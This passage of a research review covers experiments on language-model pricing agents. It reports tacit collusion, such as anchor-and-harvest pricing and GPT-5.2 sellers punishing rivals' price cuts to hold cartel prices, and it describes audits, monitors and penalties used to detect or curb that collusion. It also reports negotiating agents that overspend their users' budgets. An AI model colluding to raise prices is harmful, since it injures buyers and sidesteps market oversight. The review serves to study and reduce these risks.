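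Bichler and colleagues also ran a limited test of optimisation, in which they screened a range of set-ups and used one selection rule that favoured profit and high prices. When two copies of the winning set-up played each other, prices still ended near the competitive level. However, the rule first discarded set-ups that scored badly on measures such as regret, and this step may have removed the ones most likely to keep prices high.

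### Anchor-and-harvest

When sellers used different set-ups, Bichler and colleagues often saw a pattern they call "anchor-and-harvest". One seller keeps returning to a high price (the anchor), while the other charges slightly less and takes its customers (the harvest). Sometimes the high-priced seller briefly undercuts its rival to win customers back, then returns to the high price.

In one run, both sellers could see each other's prices. For the last 100 rounds, one seller, the anchor, charged the maximum of 0.36. The other, the harvester, matched it in two-thirds of the rounds and undercut it at 0.347 in the rest. Each seller earned 130 when they tied, while an undercut earned the harvester 247 and the anchor nothing. The harvester therefore took 66 percent of the profit. The anchor still averaged about 87 per round, compared with at most 13 if both had charged a competitive price, so it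 had reason to tolerate the undercutting.

In a second run, the harvester could not see the anchor's prices, but it learned from its own sales that high prices still worked. The sellers' prices rose and fell together, and the average market price was 0.26 instead of 0.36, still more than twice the cost. Hiding rival prices brought two summary-based agents close to competitive prices, but it did not protect buyers when one seller was setting a high anchor.

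These runs resemble Lee's markets, where the seller that held prices up earned less than those just below it. But each combination here was run only once, for 300 rounds, and the roles were not fixed. In another pairing, the raw-history agent anchored when both sellers could see prices and harvested when its rival could not see them.

### Patience, data and the number of sellers

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers' goals and information while using the same model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They ran each market ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. Two patient sellers, prompted with a discount factor of 0.95, reached an average price of 1.80, which is 22 percent above the competitive price. When one seller was instructed to care only about current profit, the price was 1.62, or 10 percent above the competitive price.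 When both sellers were given that instruction, they priced competitively.

Agents apparently need a clear instruction before they behave impatiently. Fish and colleagues told agents to mildly prefer earlier profit, which changed nothing. Keppo and colleagues, who found an effect, told agents to give future profit no weight at all.

Unequal data had a slightly larger effect. When only one seller could see its rival's past prices, the average price was 1.58, or 7 percent above the competitive level. In a typical run, the seller without data settled at 1.60, and the other learned to charge 1.55.

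The theory in Keppo and colleagues explains why the better-informed seller is the one that cheats. Let $G$ be the one-off gain from undercutting, $L$ the loss in each later round if the rival punishes it, and $\rho$ the probability that the rival notices. With a permanent punishment, a seller will keep the high price if its discount factor satisfies

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{G}{G+\rho L}$$

In the four-seller game at the monopoly price, $G$ is 0.154 and $L$ is 0.120. If rivals always notice a price cut, a discount factor of 0.56 is enough to sustain that price, as before. The required discount factor rises to 0.72 if rivals notice half the time and to 0.93 if they notice one time in ten, because undercutting is then less likely to bring retaliation.

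Adding sellers also weakened coordination, but by less than Keppo and colleagues report. They compare every market with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, although the competitive price falls as more sellers join. The table uses each market's own competitive price, calculated from the demand formula.

| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Rise above it | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
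| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price exactly. With four sellers, the price was 23 percent above the competitive level, rather than the reported 11 percent. With five, it was 15 percent above, rather than the reported 3 percent. The 15 percent is an underestimate because prices among five sellers never converged, and the five-seller price of 1.51 is the average of the lowest price in the final round.

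Keppo and colleagues also ended each run as soon as prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds. Lee decided against early stopping because a pilot showed that it would cut off late price changes, more so for some models than for others. Some of the differences between Keppo and colleagues' markets could therefore be due to when the runs stopped.

A smaller set of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini is less reassuring for buyers. Two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. Making one seller impatient lowered the average to 2.00, and giving one seller less data lowered it to 2.09, both still above the monopoly price. The drop to 2.00 also made the sellers much more profitable, because 2.31 was too high even for a cartel. If both sellers charge the average price, the drop raises their gain from about 14 percent to about 96 percent of the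 extra profit from full collusion.

### Whether mixing models lowers prices

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile, but Lee finds that mixing models does not by itself reduce collusion. Their results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions, because Keppo and colleagues mostly gave one model different goals or data, while Lee gave different models the same goal and data.

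Keppo and colleagues found that mixing language models had little effect on prices. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one reached a price of 1.78, almost the same as two large models, but took more than twice as long. Prices failed to converge only when a language model faced a Q-learning seller, and they ended 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level.

In Lee's experiment, the average collusion index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in same-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT accounts for the lower average in mixed markets. Among the other three models, mixed pairs averaged 0.66 and same-model markets 0.58. Lee also cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

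Of Lee's eleven markets, the one with all four models had the lowest average price and the highest consumer surplus. This is the best evidence that diversity helps buyers, but it isn't strong. On Lee's main statistical test, the effect is no longer significant after correcting for testing seven mixed markets at once. This market also contained GPT, which kept other markets from settling too, so diversity may not be the cause.

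Sellers' use of different providers is therefore weak protection for buyers. Which models are in the market, what information they receive and what their users ask for matter more. None of these experiments tests the theory in which a provider retrains a shared model on its users' profits, because the models did not change during the runs.

### Divided markets and low bids

Sellers can also avoid competing by staying out of each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two firms choose how much of two products to make. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity. In the main version, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. The firms couldn't communicate, and both used the same model, one of six tested.

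In a representative 50-round run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each firm ended up making only the product it could make more cheaply. Consumer surplus fell to 73 percent of its competitive level. Neither firm returned to the market it had left, although under the market model's formulas returning would have been profitable in the short run. If a rival makes 60 units, the monopoly quantity, a returning firm can earn 200 in a round by making 20.

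A complete division of the market at monopoly prices would raise each firm's profit by 25 percent and cut consumer surplus by a third. Total gains would fall by only 3 percent, because the cheaper producer would make every unit. The specialisation is therefore partly efficient, and the harm comes from the firms restricting output afterwards. Only a few of the six models clearly harmed consumers this way. GPT-4.1 also divided the market in a run where the costs differed by just 1, so there was almost no efficiency gain to justify it.

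Buyers' agents can coordinate too. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, with the higher bidder paying its own bid. Competition should push bids up to the item's full value. When told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents each earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value per auction, so the seller received about 77 percent of it. When told instead that higher bids win more often, they each earned 0.6 percent and the seller received almost the full value. This small test of 24 runs suggests that buyer power may be as sensitive to prompt wording as pricing is.

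The bidders could not talk to each other. But Lee cites work by Agrawal and colleagues (2025) on double auctions, where buyers and sellers both make offers, which found that language-model sellers colluded more when they could exchange messages. Fish and colleagues also point to an experiment by the AI company Andon Labs in which agents used communication channels to collude. Communication moves collusion from tacit toward explicit, so pricing games without messages may understate the risk in markets where agents negotiate in ordinary language.

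### What the simulations leave out

No new seller can enter these simulated markets, although high prices attract competitors. If two sellers both charge 1.80 in the logit game, a third with a similar product could charge 1.54, win 54 percent of buyers and cut each of the others' profits by more than half. High prices are therefore more worrying where entry is slow or expensive.

Demand in these simulations is also far simpler than in a real shop. Fish and colleagues added small random shocks in one test and gave one seller a better product in another, and prices stayed above the competitive level. Real sellers have to manage stock, price thousands of related products and deal with customers who shop around or wait for a sale.

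The simulated firms have no managers. A real shop's manager would probably notice if a high price drove away nearly all the customers, so the most extreme results are unlikely to last. But managers may not restore competition. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with stronger cognitive skills favoured high prices, while those with weaker skills favoured undercutting.

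Many of the results come from small or old models, and larger current ones may behave differently. More reasoning has not eliminated high prices so far. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 agents at a high reasoning setting, and the agents' prices ended a little over halfway to the monopoly level. Bichler and colleagues ran the newer GPT-5.6 Terra in their winner-takes-all market. Without reasoning, a raw-history agent and a summary-based agent both charged the maximum and split the profit. With medium reasoning, the market price was still 0.34, but one seller took 96 percent of the profit.

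## Simulated tests of enforcement and remedies

Most simulated sellers charge more than the competitive price, but that alone does not show collusion. A seller may have misread its market, added a fixed markup to its cost or copied a round number. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) reports examples of all three in the two-seller pricing game. In that game, each unit costs 1, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

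The main model tested was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. Before any training for the game, it typically charged 8.60 and earned about an eighth of the competitive profit. One kind of training led it to charge its cost plus 0.50 whatever its rival did, and another led it to charge exactly 2.00, twice its cost. Two sellers that both charge 2.00 earn 50 percent more than competitive sellers, so they look like a successful cartel. But when one of these sellers cut its price, the other did not respond, and the price cut increased the first seller's profit.

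Such sellers keep prices high out of habit, not through enforcement. Buyers may pay the same price in both cases, but a single seller can break the habit and profit by charging less, whereas under enforcement it would lose money by cutting its price.

### Forcing a seller to cheat

To tell the two apart, Tran and Yu make an exact copy, or clone, of a running market, including every agent's price history, notes and future random draws. In the clone, they force one seller to cut its price for a single round, often by 10 percent. They then let both markets run for several more rounds and compare the rival's prices. Because the markets are otherwise the same, the cut should explain any difference. (Models that run on OpenAI's servers do not always repeat their answers exactly, which makes those comparisons noisier but does not bias them.)

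Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and in the clone one of them cheats by cutting its price to 1.63. If the rival matches the cut, it charges 1.63 in the next round of the clone and 1.81 in the same round of the original. The difference of 0.18 equals the cut, so the rival's response is 1 per unit of the cut.

A rival that cares only about its current profit will also want to charge less when its competitor is cheaper. In this game it lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 of the competitor's cut, so a smaller response does not prove punishment. The table applies the demand formula to the example, assuming that the cheat returns to 1.81 after one round, that the rival responds for one round, and that profit one round later counts for 95 percent as much. The cut itself raises the cheat's profit from 0.328 to 0.367.

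| Rival's response per unit of the cut | Rival's next price | Cheat's next profit | Total gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the cut) | 1.81 | 0.328 | +0.039 |
| 0.43 (maximises current profit) | 1.73 | 0.286 | about 0 |
| 1 (matches the cut) | 1.63 | 0.230 | −0.054 |
| 1.3 (goes below the cut) | 1.58 | 0.202 | −0.081 |

A rival that only maximises its current profit can still make a price cut unprofitable, so an unprofitable cut is weak evidence of punishment by itself. Tran and Yu therefore also look for a response clearly larger than such a rival would make.

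Tran and Yu also ran placebo tests with agents that could not be colluding, such as a lone trader or sellers told to care only about the current round. These tests exposed a problem with earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues had found that a GPT-4 seller's price tends to follow its rival's previous price, as it would if the seller were punishing its rival. In the placebo test with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, this tendency was twice as strong, although the sellers had no reason to punish anyone.

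Another check multiplies every cost, price and valuation by ten, as if the currency unit had changed. The market is otherwise the same, so a seller that sets its price according to the market should charge ten times as much, whether or not it colludes. Most prompted models failed this check. Mistral-7B's price fell from 75 percent of the way between the competitive and monopoly prices to 9 percent, so its original high price depended at least partly on the size of the numbers.

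Finally, the audit has to detect agents that do punish price cuts. Tran and Yu instructed Qwen3-8B sellers to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with one round at the competitive price. These sellers lowered their prices by 1.72 for each unit of a rival's cut, and cheating lost money. Q-learners, the trial-and-error algorithms that Calvano and colleagues had already found to punish cuts, lowered theirs by 1.30 per unit. They also lowered their prices after a rival *raised* its price, so they seem to punish any departure from the usual price.

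### Few prompted agents punish

Tran and Yu prompted nine language models to set prices, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Run at high reasoning effort with the profit prompt from Fish and colleagues, it matched a 10 percent cut almost exactly, with a response of 1.01. A version told to ignore the future had a response of 0.45, about what maximising current profit would produce.

GPT-5.2's notes contained explicit rules for matching a competitor's price cut without going below it. One seller's stated aim was "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". These rules work like a shop's promise to match any lower price, because a rival that cuts its price wins extra customers for only one round.

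But willingness to punish did not reliably produce high profits. Only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, and average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. When Tran and Yu retested those two sessions, the rival matched every price cut in full. Because they chose the sessions after seeing the results, the retest confirms that enforcement can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

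As in Lee's markets, the agents' written responses were a poor predictor of their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses and did retaliate, while some of the open models mentioned them in up to 16 percent of their responses but never retaliated.

### What training teaches

Firms may also train their agents on simulated markets. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn more. Tran and Yu's main method runs eight sessions side by side and favours prices that led to more profit than the group's average. If the model chooses the same price in all eight, it has no different prices to compare and stops learning.

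Qwen3-0.6B was trained against different rivals, and each trained model was then paired with a copy of itself. The table shows one typical run for each rival. Gains are measured in units of one round's competitive profit.

| Rival in training | Price when paired with itself | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| A seller that copies its last price | 2.00 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
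| A seller that often undercuts | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Training the model against a copy of itself (self-play) produced a fixed markup of 0.50. This was close to the competitive markup of 0.47, but the model kept it when the currency changed and the competitive markup was 4.73. Self-play gave the model no reason to learn punishment, because a copy never systematically undercuts it. The learning signal also disappeared once all the copies charged the same price. Q-learners avoid this problem because they keep trying random prices, so they regularly face undercutting and learn which responses are profitable.

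Against a rival that copied its last price, the model learned that undercutting brings only one good round, so it kept its price high. The rival never undercut first, so the model never learned how to respond. Tran and Yu describe these agents as deterred, meaning that they avoid undercutting because they expect punishment but don't punish others for it. Another seller could therefore undercut them and take their customers without being punished.

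The undercutting rival charged 10 to 25 percent less than the monopoly price in about half the rounds. A sufficiently harsh price war would have stopped the undercutting for ten rounds and earned the model about 5 percent more than matching the cuts. But in each run the model started a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to price cuts, too rarely to learn that it worked. It learned to match cuts instead, which paid off immediately because the rival then returned to the monopoly price.

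Matching then enforced high prices when the model competed with a copy of itself. Tran and Yu repeated this training nine times with different random draws, and four of the resulting pairs held high prices and made a 10 percent cut unprofitable, two of them only narrowly. Even in a pair that enforced its price, cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable because both sellers were charging more than the monopoly price. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other until prices fell to cost or below.

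A firm could therefore create an enforcer by accident when it trains its agent to cope with aggressive competitors. The danger is greatest if competing firms deploy the same trained model. Prices alone would not reveal an enforcer, because the deterred pairs and the enforcing pairs both charged 2.00 and earned the same profits.

How often this would happen with larger models is unknown. The trained models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and four successes in nine runs are compatible with a true rate from 14 to 79 percent. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was the only model in Tran and Yu's pricing tests that outsiders cannot download and run. A test that cuts a price for only one round would also fail to detect sellers that punish only repeated undercutting. The results show that high prices often have causes other than enforcement, but they do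 not rule out that today's strongest agents would enforce them.

### Restraint without enforcement in trading

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a financial market in which agents trade cautiously although no one makes them. These agents privately know what an asset is worth, while others trade at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders. A large order moves the price toward the asset's true value, which leaves less profit for every informed trader. The informed traders therefore earn more as a group if they are all cautious, much as sellers do when they restrict output.

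The traders were Q-learners that could not communicate, and they made more than competitive profits in two ways. When there was little random trading and prices reflected information poorly, they learned a trigger strategy. They traded cautiously until the price moved unusually far, which suggested that someone was cheating, and then traded aggressively. When there was more random trading or prices reflected information better, this strategy could not work, but the traders still traded cautiously because of a bias in how they learned.

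A simple example shows how the bias arises. A cautious order always earns 1.0. An aggressive order earns either 2.2 or 0.2 with equal probability, for an average of 1.2. The algorithm maximizes only the current round's expected payoff, and each new result counts for 15 percent of its estimate. If it starts with the correct estimate of 1.2 for aggressive orders, one unlucky result lowers the estimate to 1.05 and a second lowers it to 0.92. That is below the cautious order's 1.0, so the algorithm stops placing aggressive orders and rarely gets new results that could correct the estimate. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because the algorithm keeps placing aggressive orders and later results bring the estimate back down.

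If each result counted for only 1 percent, it would take 23 unlucky results in a row to cause the same mistake. Consistent with this, Dou and colleagues find that traders in these markets earn more when their algorithms forget past results faster. They also find that reducing random trading strengthens the trigger strategy but weakens the bias, and that patience matters only for the trigger strategy.

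Tran and Yu's audit confirms that the bias can arise without enforcement. Their Q-learning traders went 86 percent of the way from competitive to cartel behaviour, yet when one of them traded more aggressively, its rival did not react and the deviation was profitable. Traders that ignored the future traded even less aggressively, although future punishment could not deter them. The restraint disappeared when the algorithm also calculated what orders it had not placed would have earned and updated its estimates for them.

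The audit gave less support to the trigger strategy. In a low-noise market like the one in Dou and colleagues' study, rivals responded to aggressive trading, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

Language models that trade can also look collusive simply because they barely adjust to the market. In a market with heavy random trading, two competitive traders would each order 1.41 units for every unit of the asset's value, and two cartel members would each order 1.06. Qwen3-8B ordered 0.93, which made it look collusive. With a quarter as much random trading, the competitive and cartel figures fall to 0.35 and 0.27, but Qwen3-8B still ordered 0.80, more than twice the competitive amount, so it looked highly competitive. Across 140 tests of language-model traders without instructions to punish, Tran and Yu found only two significant responses to cheating, about as many as chance would produce.

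Authorities that look for messages between traders would find none in any of these cases. In an interview with Rogelberg (2025) in *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, Goldstein argues that communication is the wrong thing to look for when algorithms collude.

### Warnings, penalties and new sellers

Telling agents not to collude is the easiest remedy to apply, but it may achieve very little. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested it in the two-product market of Lin and colleagues, where firms can avoid competition by each concentrating on one product. They ran 90 simulations with no rule, 90 with a ban on collusion written into the prompt and 90 with external rules and penalties. Each group covered six pairings of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

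In the third group, a program monitored how the firms divided the market. It issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Each round, firms received a notice of their current status and how to improve it.

| | No rule | Written ban | Rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe market division | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

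A run counted as severe if, for example, a firm devoted more than about 84 percent of its output to one product, compared with a competitive share of 64 percent. The ban lowered the average score for xAI's Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised the average for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Penalties lowered the score in all six pairings.

The logic of the penalties is simple. If $p$ is the chance that the monitor acts, $S$ the resulting penalty and $\Delta\pi$ the extra profit from colluding, collusion does not pay when

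$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

If colluding brings an extra 100 dollars and the monitor catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty must be at least 400 dollars to cancel the expected gain. The firms did not always comply from the start, and the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

The scores may overstate the improvement, because the monitor looked for the same patterns that the scores measure. A firm could avoid fines by making a little more of its second product without competing much harder. Some specialisation is also efficient, so penalties that discourage it could raise costs.

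*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, September 2026) tested remedies in the two-seller pricing game using DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows results with the profit prompt from Fish and colleagues. The index is based on prices, not profits.

| Remedy | Average price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 0.24 |
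| Hidden penalties for high prices | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 |

The warning helped more than the other study's written ban, but prices still ended above the competitive level in six of the seven runs with a warning. The hidden penalties rose with how far and how long a seller had overcharged. Sellers did not know the formula and saw only their reduced profits, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a regulator. Penalties can therefore work even if agents do not understand why a high price earns less.

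The third seller chose random prices around 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, so it did not undercut aggressively. Its presence lowered the competitive price to about 1.38, and the two AI sellers charged less than that. Garra cautions that prices below the competitive level are not necessarily a sensible goal and that adding a real seller is a much bigger intervention than a fine. The differences between remedies are rough estimates because they come from one model and only seven runs per remedy.

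These penalties would also be harder to apply in a real market, because Garra's formula uses the exact competitive and monopoly prices, which an authority would have to estimate from incomplete data on costs and demand.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Neither study of remedies forced a seller to cheat, so it is unclear whether the penalties stopped sellers from punishing cheating or changed their habits. The audit still suggests which remedies to try first.

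| Cause of restraint | Sign in the audit | Most promising remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misread market or fixed rule | Rivals ignore a cut, and prices may depend on the currency unit | Better data and tests of lower prices |
| Learning bias | Agents that ignore the future hold back too | Slower forgetting, or estimates for untried actions |
| Deterred sellers | Rivals ignore a cut, and it pays | A seller willing to undercut |
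| Enforced collusion | Rivals respond strongly, and a cut loses money | Penalties larger than the gain from colluding, or a new seller |

Firms have a reason to fix the first three problems themselves, since a firm that does can take business from its rivals. Dou and colleagues are less optimistic about trading. When they let algorithms choose how sophisticated to be, the algorithms could settle on simpler versions, even though any one of them could have gained by upgrading alone. A human manager who noticed this might well upgrade.

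When collusion is enforced, no seller gains by cutting its price alone, so pressure to lower prices has to come from outside the colluding group. Providers could test for enforcement before release by placing each pricing agent in a simulated market with copies of itself and forcing one of them to cut its price. For agents already in use, Tran and Yu suggest using a replica of the agent's market or comparing similar real markets, though the comparisons would give less precise results.

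## Experiments on negotiation between unequal agents

In a negotiation, unlike in the pricing game, the price a user gets depends on how well their agent bargains compared with the other side's. A weak agent may miss deals or get worse prices, and its user may never find out.

### The design of Project Deal

Anthropic set up its office market partly to measure how much worse off users are with a weaker agent. Claude interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Their answers shaped their agents' instructions. Each participant had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

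Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, its frontier model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know about the two models. One of the all-Opus copies was real, and people later met to exchange the goods. Its agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

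Simply averaging prices could mislead. If a strong agent sells a jacket for $30 and a weak one sells a mug for $5, the difference mostly reflects the goods. But the same owners offered the same jacket and mug in every copy, with the same instructions. If the jacket fetches $30 with a strong agent and $27 with a weak one, and the mug $8 and $5, the better model is worth about $3 to a seller. Anthropic's regression makes this comparison for all 782 deals in the four copies at once:

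$$p_{ir} = \alpha_i + \lambda_r + \beta_S S_{ir} + \beta_B B_{ir} + \varepsilon_{ir}$$

Here $p_{ir}$ is the price of item $i$ in copy $r$. The term $\alpha_i$ captures everything fixed about the item, $\lambda_r$ captures anything specific to one copy, and $\varepsilon_{ir}$ is random variation. $S_{ir}$ is 1 if Opus represented the seller and 0 if Haiku did, and $B_{ir}$ is defined the same way for the buyer. Anthropic estimates $\beta_S$ at $2.68 and $\beta_B$ at −$2.45, so Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The estimates use the 161 items that sold at least twice.

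Opus sellers got a raw average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the effect of the buyer's model in the regression, probably because the two kinds of pairs also traded different items.

The experiment randomly assigned models but not trading partners. An Opus agent may have found a keener buyer instead of bargaining harder with the same one, so Anthropic warns that the estimates could be too high. This hardly matters to the user, since finding a keener buyer is part of an agent's job.

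### Whether deals happen

Participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku, a large difference given that the average participant in the real market took part in only 5.4. The evidence is weaker for sales alone. An item was about 7 percentage points more likely to sell with an Opus agent, but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Some of the extra deals probably came at other participants' expense, since a bike that one agent buys is no longer available to the others. Giving everyone Opus might therefore add far fewer than two deals per person.

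Closing more deals is not always good for the user. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate with each other over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget. OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models from Alibaba closed many deals at low margins. GPT-4o-mini earned the highest margin per deal but closed few. GPT-4.1 balanced margin with number of deals and made 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

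Some agents made deals they should have refused. As a buyer, the smallest Qwen model exceeded its user's budget 12 percent of the time, and as a seller it accepted a price below cost 8 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall but exceeded its budget in 2.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for GPT-4o-mini. These rates may overstate the problem in ordinary shopping, because Zhu and colleagues included budgets below the seller's cost, where the buyer should always walk away.

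When the user's budget was 20 percent above the retail price, some agents made a different error and paid more than retail, often after the seller asked for the budget and the agent revealed it. Agents also bargained less hard when the budget was larger, and the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the largest budget than at the smallest. Part of that gap is automatic, because a buyer with a budget below the retail price can only accept a discounted offer. Still, a user who wants a good price should probably set a tight spending limit.

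Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, come close to a replication with newer models, but use simulated contracts instead of household goods. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba held 9,840 negotiations. In each, the buyer knew what demand would be, the seller did not, and the two had to agree on a quantity and a payment. They reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time, but the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle tier and none for the strongest. Software that checks each contract for a loss before the agent signs would catch these errors.

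### How the gains are split

A difference of about $2.50 is roughly a fifth of the $12 median price in Project Deal, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because a few expensive items can account for much of an average in dollars. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, after asking for $60 and attracting several bidders. Haiku asked for $40 and sold it for $35 after a buyer bargained. Across the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. If the ruby and the bike are among those 44, they make up over a third of the total difference. At about $2.50 per deal, a participant with 5.4 deals would gain roughly $14 over the week.

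If everyone switched from Haiku to Opus, the two effects would almost cancel, and the average price would rise by 23 cents. The price advantage of a better agent therefore comes mainly from other people not having one.

Project Deal was also a low-stakes test. The participants were volunteers from one company who traded small items with money from their employer, and some told their agents to be nice to colleagues. A car dealer's agent has more reason to exploit a weak opponent, so the gap could be wider in commerce. But a car buyer would probably read the deal before accepting it, which could narrow the gap.

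Zhu and colleagues measured the gap for more expensive goods. Their baseline is a negotiation in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models they tested, represents both sides. The table shows the results when a weaker model replaced it on one side.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
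| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports the largest loss as 14 percent of the seller's profit. But the table compares what buyers paid, and a seller's costs do not fall with the price. If the wholesale cost is 80 percent of the price, a 14 percent price cut removes about 70 percent of the profit. The payments averaged about $1.4 million, so the last column mostly reflects home sales and is weak evidence about phones.

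The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. The choice of seller changed the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while the choice of buyer changed it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Liang and Xu found a similar imbalance. When GPT-5.2 represented both sides, the buyer got 37.9 percent of the gains, and replacing the buyer's agent with the weaker GPT-5-mini lowered that only to 35.2 percent. Swapping the stronger and weaker models between buyer and seller moved the split by roughly 17 points, which suggests that most of the effect comes from weakening the seller. People who sell a car or their own services may therefore have more to lose from a weak agent than people who shop. In Project Deal, though, the buyer's and seller's models mattered about equally.

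Across providers, a model's general ability was a poor predictor of its share of the gains. Against other providers' flagship models, Google's Gemini took 67 percent of the gains as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller. Alibaba's flagship Qwen model is also highly capable, but it kept only 27 percent as a seller. Ability may predict results best among models from the same provider, like the two that Anthropic compared.

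Users also cannot rely on a larger model to negotiate better. Larger Qwen models did better in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports no consistent link between size and performance. Training can matter more. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), training on simulated sales raised a 30-billion-parameter seller's share of the surplus from 5 to 70 percent and its deal rate from 36 to 83 percent. It also stopped the model from selling below cost, which it had done 15 percent of the time. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a trained seller of the same size captured 34 percent of the surplus in a market with several products, compared with 20 percent for GPT-5.4.

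Some agents get weak results because they give in too early. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Doubao 2.0 Pro closed deals in 2.1 rounds on average with a surplus score of 0.55, while Claude Opus 4.6 took 4.4 rounds and scored at least 0.75. A user who sees only how quickly an agent reached agreement could mistake Doubao for the better negotiator.

### What users contribute

Some Project Deal participants asked their agents to bargain aggressively, but this made no clear difference to prices. Buyers who asked for it did not pay less. Sellers who asked for it sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the remaining difference of about $1 was not statistically significant.

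Imas, Lee and Misra reached nearly the opposite conclusion about users in *Agentic Interactions* (2026). Participants wrote instructions for agents that bargained over a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each deal divided $4,000 between them. Each participant wrote instructions for both the buyer's and the seller's agent, and could test them in simulations as often as they liked before submitting.

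In research by Imas and colleagues, results varied at least as much between agents instructed by different participants as between people who negotiated for themselves. Participants' traits explained about 17 percent of the variation, although the agents had no information about those traits. Gender and personality both affected results, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and expect it to become a new source of inequality.

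In Project Deal, Claude interviewed every participant and turned the answers into a prompt, which probably evened out differences in skill, whereas Imas and colleagues had people write whole strategies themselves. Anthropic tested only whether a participant had asked for aggression, which is a small part of what instructions can contain. Neither study involved much money; in the car experiment, an even split in both roles earned a participant a $2 bonus.

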